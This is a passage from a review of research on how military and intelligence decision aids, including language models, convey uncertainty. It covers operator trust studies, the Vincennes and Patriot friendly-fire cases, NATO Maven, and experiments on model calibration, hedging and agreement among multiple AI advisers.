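The results do not fully support the report's conclusion that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and situational awareness, because no soldiers took part and awareness did not improve. Trust stayed flat in the third group, and it is unclear whether that was a failure. The uncertainty information may have kept students from trusting the robot too much, or it may have cluttered the screen. The students only watched the robot and answered questions, so they made no decisions that could show which explanation is right.

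Mercado and colleagues (2016), a team that included Chen, had participants direct several unmanned vehicles and choose between two plans that an agent ranked for each mission. The agent's first choice was wrong on three missions in eight because it lacked some outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants chose better, without taking longer, as the display added reasons and then predictions with uncertainty. This is stronger evidence for the approach, and it fits the earlier argument that people improve on an aid when they have information it lacks. But the display added the predictions and their uncertainty together, so the uncertainty may have contributed little.

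### Senior officials and AI-based intelligence

Further from the battlefield, a report may pass through several analysts before it reaches a minister's adviser. The UK's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied this audience for the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

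The officials scrutinised these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They had more confidence in AI for detecting that something had happened than for explaining why. They were therefore willing to start an investigation based on its findings, but not to take high-stakes action on those findings alone. They were also more willing to accept a finding when non-AI sources whose reasoning they could follow supported it.

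The preference for events over causes makes sense for a classifier, which learns which patterns occur together and may have no information about their causes. The demand for corroboration also makes sense if the sources are independent. Hughes and colleagues warn that an early AI report could anchor people's judgment and leave later human analysis with too little influence. An analyst who looks for support after reading the AI's result might well find some, and the officials would then count it as a second opinion even though the AI had influenced the search.

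Technical knowledge varied widely among the officials. Those who had it led the conversation, and others dropped out of parts of it. One who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a main report that anyone can read, with technical details available on request, and short, optional expert briefings just before important meetings.

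They also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and consistency over time, and then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence" that feeds into the usual probability and confidence terms. A single rating is easier to read, but readers can't tell from it which measure was weak. If they knew accuracy was poor, they would have reason to look for other evidence, whereas poor consistency would be a reason to ask how the model has performed recently.

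In the exercise, officials commented on invented results while researchers watched, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that being observed may have changed the officials' behaviour. Nothing depended on their answers, so they could be cautious without consequence. The study also excluded tactical decisions, so its findings don't show how a watch officer with a minute to act would treat the same classifier.

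### Why trust lags behind reliability

Operators' trust carries over from one moment to the next and changes less as they gain experience, as described in the first section. Suppose an operator has seen 100 of an aid's outputs, 90 of them right, when a change in the weather cuts its accuracy to 60%. After 20 outputs in the new weather, 12 of them right, the aid's overall record is still 102 out of 120, or 85%. After 100 outputs in the new weather, 60 of them right, it is 75%. An operator who bases their trust on the aid's whole record will therefore trust it too much for a long time.

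Judging an aid by its recent outputs is faster but less steady. An aid that is still right 90% of the time will make two or more errors in a run of five about 8% of the time, so two quick errors are weak evidence of a change. Eight errors in 20 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand runs. Software could count errors and alert the operator when there are too many to be likely by chance, as long as someone finds out which outputs were wrong.

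Marusich and colleagues use the term hysteresis for the operator's delay in adjusting to a change in an aid's reliability. They fear that the delay could build up when reliability keeps changing, because the operator is always responding to how the aid used to perform. They cite evidence that prompting people when they rely on an aid too much or too little can reduce the delay. They also point out that stated trust and actual reliance may change at different speeds, so a study that measures only one of them can misjudge how fast people adapt.

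Another approach is to make people think before they see the aid's answer. In a search task similar to reading medical scans, people missed fewer targets when the computer's marks appeared only after they had searched for themselves. Marusich and colleagues suggest asking users for their confidence both before and after they see the AI's output, which would expose a mismatch. Such steps take time, so they would suit analysts better than soldiers who have only seconds to decide.

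### Haste, fatigue and experience

Time pressure changes both how and how much people use an aid. Swaroop and colleagues, whose work Marusich and colleagues cite, had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help and found that time pressure changed which kind was most useful. People who relied on the AI too much in one set of puzzles also tended to do so in the next, so an aid might be able to identify them and adapt its display.

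In the headset study, points and the risk of a sudden end to the trial cut soldiers' average response time to 3.3 seconds, from 15.7 in the team's previous experiment. An estimate that updates ten times a second could change 33 times in that time. A soldier who glances at it once sees only one of those values, which does little to show that the AI is unsure.

Tiredness affects people's confidence more than their use of automatic cues. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with the help of such cues. The cues did not improve performance when people were alert, but detection with the cues held up as people tired. However, people became more confident in their false alarms when tired. An officer taking a report at the end of a night watch should therefore be wary of how sure the person giving it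 sounds.

Experienced operators can rely on a decision aid more than novices do. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners acted on the aid's alerts more often than novices did, and were more willing to take no action when it gave none. The two groups' stated trust did not differ significantly. Stated trust correlated with acting on alerts only among the novices, so a questionnaire might predict a recruit's behaviour better than a veteran's. Three of the 15 certified screeners chose to work without the aid and are not in this comparison, which probably makes certified screeners look more willing to rely on it than they generally are.

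Experience with AI may matter separately from job experience. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after seeing advice attributed to an AI or to a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was greatest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and whether the adviser's description made it seem highly competent also mattered.

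The participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their knowledge of AI instead of assigning it, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve. Still, the result suggests that a short introduction to the basics, like the briefing that Hughes and colleagues recommend for officials, could take someone from mild distrust to too much trust unless it also includes examples of the AI being wrong.

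### What practice with feedback achieves

Practice may improve decisions more than instruction does. Kusumastuti, Files and colleagues, several of them from the Army Research Laboratory, ran two experiments, with 118 and 56 people, on combining uncertain information about positions in two dimensions. The displays showed the uncertainty as a scatter of possible positions, a summary outline or a full distribution. After brief practice with feedback, people made faster and more accurate decisions. They also improved on types of display they had not practised with, which suggests that they had learned something about uncertainty itself rather than just getting used to one display.

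This is encouraging for forces that must use a partner's unfamiliar software. But the task was artificial, and a test soon after practice can't show whether people keep the skill for months or can use it under fire.

Practice may also account for some of an aid's apparent benefit. In the mine-hunting study, accuracy without the aid rose from 70% in the first set of images to 84% in a later set, although participants had received feedback only during training. If Knocton and colleagues had compared the aided sets with the first set alone, the aid would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points. A test of a new display should therefore give people enough practice without it first.

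Practice also needs to include the aid's failures. The people with the delayed map were clearly warned and still shot at friendly forces. A unit that will depend on such a map should therefore rehearse with one that is sometimes late, and show its soldiers afterwards whom they hit.

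## What do past incidents and systems now in service show?

Official investigations have examined two cases in which mistaken shots killed people. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misreported correct data from the ship's combat system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a friendly aircraft, and the Patriot's crew accepted the classification.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

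On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, combined radar tracks with other data and displayed the result to the crew. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the system's recordings with the crew's testimony.

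The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner and less than four minutes after he learned of it as a possible threat. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

Much of what the crew believed about the aircraft came from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. All aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout. Early in the flight, however, the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. His equipment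 kept listening for replies from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because he had to move its listening range by hand. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

Another crew member then attached the label "F-14" to the airliner's symbol on one of the large screens. The label did not show that it was based on a single reply. When an operator queried the aircraft again, he received only a Mode III reply.

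The large screens could show a contact's course and speed but not its current altitude, which appeared as a number on a small readout at each console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one. The recordings show that the aircraft climbed throughout, but one operator recalled an altitude of 12,000 feet at a distance of 25 nautical miles and 7,800 feet at 10 nautical miles. The true altitudes at those distances were about 8,400 and 12,950 feet.

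In the final minute, the crew member who coordinated tactical information reported over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first such report, the captain decided to fire.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator, under stress and already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Investigators also considered a simpler explanation possible, that he was calling out the distance, "15, 14, 13", and his listeners mistook the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet.

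### What was missing, hidden or overlooked

Aegis had no information about the type of aircraft. Its radar could not tell an airliner from a fighter by size, and nobody on the ship could know whether the pilot had heard its warnings. Investigators thought he was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency. If an attacker and a busy airline pilot would each leave the warnings unanswered nine times in ten, silence should not change the odds that the aircraft is an attacker.

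The equipment held some information that gave reason for doubt, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The supervisor's indicator could display a reply that the combat system had not matched to any track, which is how a code from somewhere else was taken as evidence about the airliner. The large screens showed the "F-14" label but not that the aircraft was climbing, which would have counted against an attack.

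The crew also had contrary evidence that they did not use. The console readouts showed the aircraft climbing, and the combat system had no Mode II code for it. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

No display gave the crew a base rate for commercial traffic, and they could not estimate it well from experience. In the month before, U.S. ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But the region's air traffic control centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights a week. The ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the 2 in 150 is a poor guide to an ordinary departure from Bandar Abbas, where ten civilian flights were scheduled that day.

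Senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have changed the outcome. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive. He also argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the problem started with that category, which presumed that a contact was hostile because nobody had identified it. In subjective logic, the category corresponds to an opinion with no evidence and a high base rate for "hostile".

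The US Department of Defense found no culpable conduct by the crew and said Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly towards a sea battle. The investigating officer concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected track.

The crew's errors persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had been climbing inside the corridor.

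### A display of evidence for and against

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to the Vincennes and to the opposite mistake a year earlier, when the captain of the USS Stark judged an approaching aircraft harmless and it attacked his ship. A display that only made officers slower to fire would have made disasters like the Stark's more likely.

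Hutchins and colleagues count about a dozen kinds of evidence about a contact's identity and intent, few of them decisive. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft, both harmless and threatening, fly between those altitudes. Flight 655 climbed into that range when it was about 20 miles from the ship.

In the programme's early tests, experienced officers used the Navy's existing displays. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that they confused track numbers, remembered climbing contacts as descending, and kept their first assessment of a contact whatever they learned later. These mistakes closely resemble those aboard the Vincennes, which suggests that the crew's failures were not unique to that ship.

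One part of the researchers' prototype plots a contact's altitude against its distance over time and shows the weapon ranges of both the contact and the ship. Another puts an arrow beside the altitude to show a climb or descent. A third, called "basis for assessment", lists the evidence for and against a chosen explanation, such as "threat" or "non-threat", and the assumptions an officer must make to accept it. It gives no probability. For Flight 655, such a list might have looked like this.

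| For an attacking fighter | Against | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| One Mode II reply | A second query brought only Mode III | The reply came from this aircraft |
| Reported descent | Altitude rising on every readout | The report came from a current reading |
| No answer to warnings | Airline pilots are busy during a climb | The pilot heard the warnings |
| 3 to 4 miles from the centre of the airway | The airway was 20 miles wide | Airliners keep to the centre |
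| Took off from an airfield that F-14s used | Airliners used it too | No airliner was running late |

The captain's staff could have tested the first two assumptions in seconds, and the last one was false because the airliner took off 27 minutes late. A single threat score would have hidden these assumptions. But the list gives decisive and trivial items one line each, which leaves a hurried officer to weigh them.

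Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, tried an earlier version of the prototype in a simulator. Each ran two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the prototype and two without it. When researchers stopped to ask which contacts mattered most, teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing basic sensor data to one another by voice.

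The test can't show which part of the prototype helped. Officers mostly used the parts that summarised a contact's movements and the responses due, and Morrison and colleagues expected them to turn to the evidence list when data conflicted and there was time. They argue that the list makes attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft less likely, but their evidence is the officers' ratings, not a count of mistaken attacks. This is a serious gap because the programme began in response to the shooting down of an airliner.

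The researchers dropped another part of the tested version, a row of coloured squares showing how well a contact matched the profile of a known threat. Officers disliked the squares and did not use them as intended. The squares came closer than any other part to showing the strength of a classification, so a good idea may have failed because of its format. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to combine the displays with training in the programme's last experiments, which might have reduced some of the officers' unfamiliarity with them.

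### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and shoots them down. In the 2003 Iraq War, its classification software twice misclassified a coalition aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reports that three aircrew died in the two incidents. In a third incident, a U.S. pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first.

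One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew queried the contact by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause and that a failure of the Tornado's IFF had contributed.

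The battery lacked the information that could have corrected the symbol. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working normally. The board of inquiry's summary, reproduced in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, says the battery had no voice or data link to its battalion headquarters. This may have made it harder to get the codes for another IFF mode, and the lack of those codes made the accident more likely. FlightGlobal reports that parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf.

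A plain missile symbol also could not show that the classification was uncertain. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons from around the world, so a fast, descending aircraft could meet them. The board thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. A mark such as "matches broad criteria only" would have shown them that the symbol was provisional. The Defense Science Board's public summary criticises Patriot's displays but does not describe them, so it does not establish whether the screen carried such a mark. The full report is classified.

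The screen showed the crew that a reply was missing, and they treated this as their rules required. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Accounts differ on how long the crew had. FlightGlobal reports that they had less than a minute to decide, while The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. These may be different intervals, but three minutes would have left time to call headquarters if the battery had had a working link.

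The crews' training suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile symbols would be wrong. An operator told that the software errs "once in 10,000 flights" would be unlikely to expect such a high proportion of false symbols.

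The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better links between air-defence systems and repairs to the military IFF system, which had performed very poorly in exercises before the war. The Vincennes incident gives reason to doubt that operator control would be enough by itself, because the crew overrode good data. A Patriot operator with the power to veto a launch also has little basis for using it if the display shows only a missile symbol and no IFF reply.

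### The Maven Smart System

Maven, the fusion and targeting system described in the first section, shows far more data to far more people than Aegis or Patriot did. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses Maven as its main example of software that can help allies fight together. The report examines four uses of such software: building a common operating picture, supporting targeting decisions, speeding up the release of information to partners, and translating between languages. U.S. commands already use Maven widely, including for some of these purposes.

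NATO adopted its own version, NATO Maven, unusually fast. The system gained initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, whereas accreditation can take 18 months on U.S. networks. This accreditation concerns the security of the data and the network, so it is not evidence that the system's probabilities are calibrated.

CSET recommends that governments build and calibrate confidence in these systems. Its summary of the four uses does not specify whether a Maven user sees a probability beside a detection, the age of the data or the number of independent sources behind a symbol. The Pentagon figures in the first section cover only the numbers of users and targets. These sources are therefore not enough to judge how well Maven represents uncertainty.

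Two of the four uses could remove uncertainty information even if the original screen displayed it. Disclosure rules may let a partner see a symbol but not the sensor behind it, so the partner can't tell whether its own report came from the same feed. An accurate translation of "likely" could still mislead, because NATO and the United States give the word different probability ranges. Attaching a probability and an anonymous source number to the symbol would avoid much of this without revealing the sensor.

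### Reports from current wars

Claims about AI in recent wars often leave out what its users saw. Citing a Washington Post report, Summers (2026) writes in his commentary *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the U.S. war with Iran earlier that year. "Generate" could mean anything from finding a vehicle in an image to proposing a strike, and each would need a different statement of uncertainty. A language model's fluent prose adds another problem, discussed in the next section.

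Summers also distinguishes two questions that British doctrine assigns to separate advisers. A legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. An AI's confidence that a building is a command post is relevant to the first question but barely relevant to policy concerns such as whether the strike would split a coalition. An operator could easily take a single score beside a recommended target to cover both questions.

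*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) calls Israel's Lavender system an automated target generator with a false-positive rate of 10–20%, but gives no sound basis for that figure. The Israeli military disputes such descriptions. It said in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the military did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one.

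Even a well-founded error rate is ambiguous unless it is defined. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 people are militants. If "10% false positives" means that one in ten people on the list is a civilian, a list of 2,000 names contains 200 civilians. If it means that the system flags one civilian in ten, the list contains 9,800 civilians and at most 2,000 militants, so at least 83% of the people on it are civilians. An analyst who heard only "10%" would not know which list they had. The claims about Lavender do not establish which figure, if any, its users received for an individual name.

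The same caution applies to the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Military Times tagged the article with the Minab school, which links the strike to the debate about AI targeting but is not evidence that an AI system selected the school. To attribute the strike to AI, investigators would have to establish whether a system had nominated the building, what data it had used and what the people who approved the strike had seen.

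Investigators answered most of the equivalent questions about Flight 655 within a month, because Aegis had recorded its tracks and many of its operators' actions. But they could not extract data from the part of Aegis that ran the command displays, so they never recovered a record of what the captain and his closest advisers had done at their consoles. An AI targeting system should therefore record its own output, what each user's screen showed, including any mark of uncertainty, and whether the user opened the details behind that mark.

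## What changes when the adviser is a language model?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Most of the aids in earlier sections gave a single answer, such as a vehicle type or a route forecast, but a language model can produce a page-long summary or a complete plan for a staff officer, and any sentence in it may be wrong.

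Suppose a summary makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the screen shows 95%, the officer may overlook the roughly 40% chance of at least one error. If it shows 60%, the officer may distrust a page that is mostly sound. Neither figure shows which claim to check or how much an error would matter. A wrong date for last week's patrol may do no harm, while naming the wrong bridge could ruin an operation.

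The figure would also be ambiguous for a single claim. If an intercepted call said that an attack "might" come on Thursday, it could be almost certain that a summary reported the call correctly, even though the attack had at most an even chance of happening. A score for the sentences in a summary also can't account for an important report that the summary left out.

### Where the numbers come from

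*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts the methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty into three groups, based on token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the model's stated confidence.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them. But they measure uncertainty about the next piece of text, which may be only uncertainty about wording. If a model gives "bridge" 50% and "crossing" 45%, the 50% is low because the probability is split between near-synonyms. Some developers also keep these probabilities private.

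To measure agreement, software runs the same question through the model several times and groups the answers by meaning. Suppose seven of ten answers place an enemy headquarters in one village and three in another. The entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, is 0.88 bits, compared with 0 if all ten agree. Grouping by meaning matters because ten differently worded answers could all name the same village. This method detects guesses well, but it needs many runs, and if the model misreads a report the same way every time, the entropy will be 0 even though the answers are wrong.

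The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and can cover each claim separately, but the model generates the confidence figure the same way it generates the rest of its text, and nothing forces that figure to match the model's accuracy.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the probabilities it stated when asked, using the same 554 decisions for both. In each decision, the model chose a puzzle piece from a person's description. It was right 53% of the time. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, while its stated probabilities averaged 55%. The expected calibration error was 0.44 for the token probabilities and 0.15 for the stated ones.

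The stated beliefs were hardly better at separating right choices from wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and the two methods gave 0.64 and 0.65. Asking the model for its confidence therefore made the numbers more realistic but did little more to help operators decide which choices to check.

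### How well calibrated recent models are

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) had models from six laboratories answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100, in some cases with the relevant evidence buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. With buried evidence, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers, and 22 of those were wrong. A staff that checked only answers with a stated confidence below 90 would have caught four of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was close to calibrated on the easier version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

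Another test of the GPT-5.6 family was more encouraging. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model tried the other 87. The AUROC was 0.71, so its probabilities were informative about which problems it would solve. The list excluded problems the model rated below 50%, and a wider mix would probably have been easier to rank.

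Models also differ a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones, so a headquarters has to measure a model again after an update. None of these tests used military reports, and a multiple-choice question is much easier to score than a page of claims.

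### Marking the whole answer, its arguments or its words

A single score may be too coarse for a page of text, so a decision aid could mark the uncertainty of smaller parts instead. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this on 192 adults in the United States who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, which had got four right and four wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

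One group of 48 saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure on each. The last group saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct |
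|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the doubtful words made people more likely to agree with the AI (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong, so people became more willing to accept answers but no better at judging them. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed, though the experiment did not test that.

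People who saw the argument diagram agreed with the AI no more often than the group with no uncertainty display, but they checked its answers less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in that group (an odds ratio of 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34% (0.81). They were also less confident in their own answers, by 0.40 standard deviations. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the AI's answer without looking elsewhere. But there is no clear evidence that they judged better, since none of the displays changed accuracy significantly.

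The click figures need some caution because the paper also gives this group rates of 12% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones, which can't average to 32%. The three displays also differed in the source of their numbers as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this to match current practice, but it means nobody can tell whether the effects came from how finely the answer was divided, how the display was drawn or how good the numbers were. The drop in checking is still the most worrying result for an intelligence staff, because opening the original report is often the only way to catch a bad summary.

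### Hedges and where they fall

A language model can also express doubt in words. In an early experiment from 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. Their accuracy rose, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. Poelitz and colleagues, however, summarise the experiment as showing that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

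Their own study adds a reason why a hedge might help in one setting and fail in another. It concerns referential uncertainty, or doubt about what a description refers to. A commander who orders a company to "the northern bridge" may have one bridge in mind, while the aid's map shows two that fit. In the experiment, a person who could see a target pattern but not the pieces told an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place.

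As instructions went from very precise to vague, the models' error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and their stated uncertainty rose too. When the researchers instead added look-alike pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to shift their belief to a single look-alike instead of spreading it over all the candidates. They also rarely asked which piece the person meant. When shown pictures of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6% and GPT-5 on 17%.

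Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each placement. Only 36% of the placements were right.

| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
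| The description, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw only the original message could not tell correct placements from incorrect ones at all. On average, they estimated a 78% chance that a placement was correct, more than double the true rate. The messages often just repeated the person's own vague words, which sounded like confirmation.

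The well-placed hedges helped a great deal, but the researchers placed them by looking up the correct answers, which no aid in the field can do. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, people did worse than with the description alone, because they rejected many more correct placements and about as many incorrect ones. On these placements, the model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at identifying errors. The precise description is the more practical remedy. An aid that answers "moving to the bridge at Mill Farm, the eastern of two" gives the commander something to correct, even if the software hasn't detected a possible error. Participants judged recordings and could not change what happened next, so the study doesn't show how often they would have caught the error in a live exchange.

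### Several advisers that agree

A staff might try to reduce the doubt by consulting more than one AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people in an online experiment in Japanese. In the main part, 260 of them made 50 yes-or-no predictions about a person's income, a defendant's reoffending or the outcome of a speed date. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. The advisers were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

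With three advisers instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. There was no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did no better than three on any task.

Agreement among the advisers mattered more. On the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to its answer 84% of the time, compared with 44% when one adviser dissented. When the panel was wrong, people who had been right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous, and 60% of the time if one adviser dissented. The pattern was the same but weaker on the other two tasks. One participant wrote of a majority, "I felt I had to go along." When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task.

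When three advisers that are each right 70% of the time all agree, they are right 93% of the time, but only if their errors are unrelated. As with fused reports, agreement is weak evidence when the sources overlap, and AI agents with different names and roles may run on the same language model and read the same reports. A screen that shows "three of three agree" should also show how many different models and original sources the three agents use. A lone dissent is worth showing too, since it seems to help people keep their own judgement when it is correct.

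Tsuchiya and Baba did not find that more human-like advisers changed performance on average. Their advisers gave fixed advice, whereas language models that discuss a question with one another before answering might come to agree because of the discussion itself.

### Marks for machine-written intelligence summaries

Designers at North Carolina State University worked with the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which supports U.S. intelligence, on ways to mark doubtful passages in summaries of intercepted speech and text. *Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries*, a project page by a member of the team, describes how they drew about 150 designs and narrowed them to eight. The eight include striking through the text, fading it, blurring it, filling its background to different heights, and underlining it with a zigzag. Most can show several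 degrees of doubt.

The team also separated doubt in the intercepted material from doubt that the language model adds when it summarises. The model can misread jargon, fill gaps with assumptions, take jokes or lies at face value, make claims with no source, and attach words to the wrong person or thing. In an invented example, a recording breaks off for more than five minutes between a mention of a government secretary and a remark that "he" plans an ultimatum. A summary that attributes the ultimatum to the secretary would make the same kind of mistake as the AI did with the puzzle pieces. Unlike a blur, the label "unclear who 'he' is" would direct an analyst to the gap in the recording.

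The designers judged the marks by whether they conveyed doubt at a glance, made sense on reflection, left the text readable and worked on ordinary screens. In a vote, analysts preferred simple marks such as strikethrough and fading. The team also checked that the colours met accessibility standards. But nobody measured whether analysts who saw the marks found more errors or made better judgements.

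Both favourites could mislead an analyst. In the wildfire experiments described earlier, transparency made people respond less to a risk, so a faded sentence in a summary may look unimportant when it is the one that most needs checking. Strikethrough usually means that an editor has deleted the words, so an analyst might skip a claim that is uncertain but true. The shading experiment also suggests that marking some of the text may make readers trust the rest too much.

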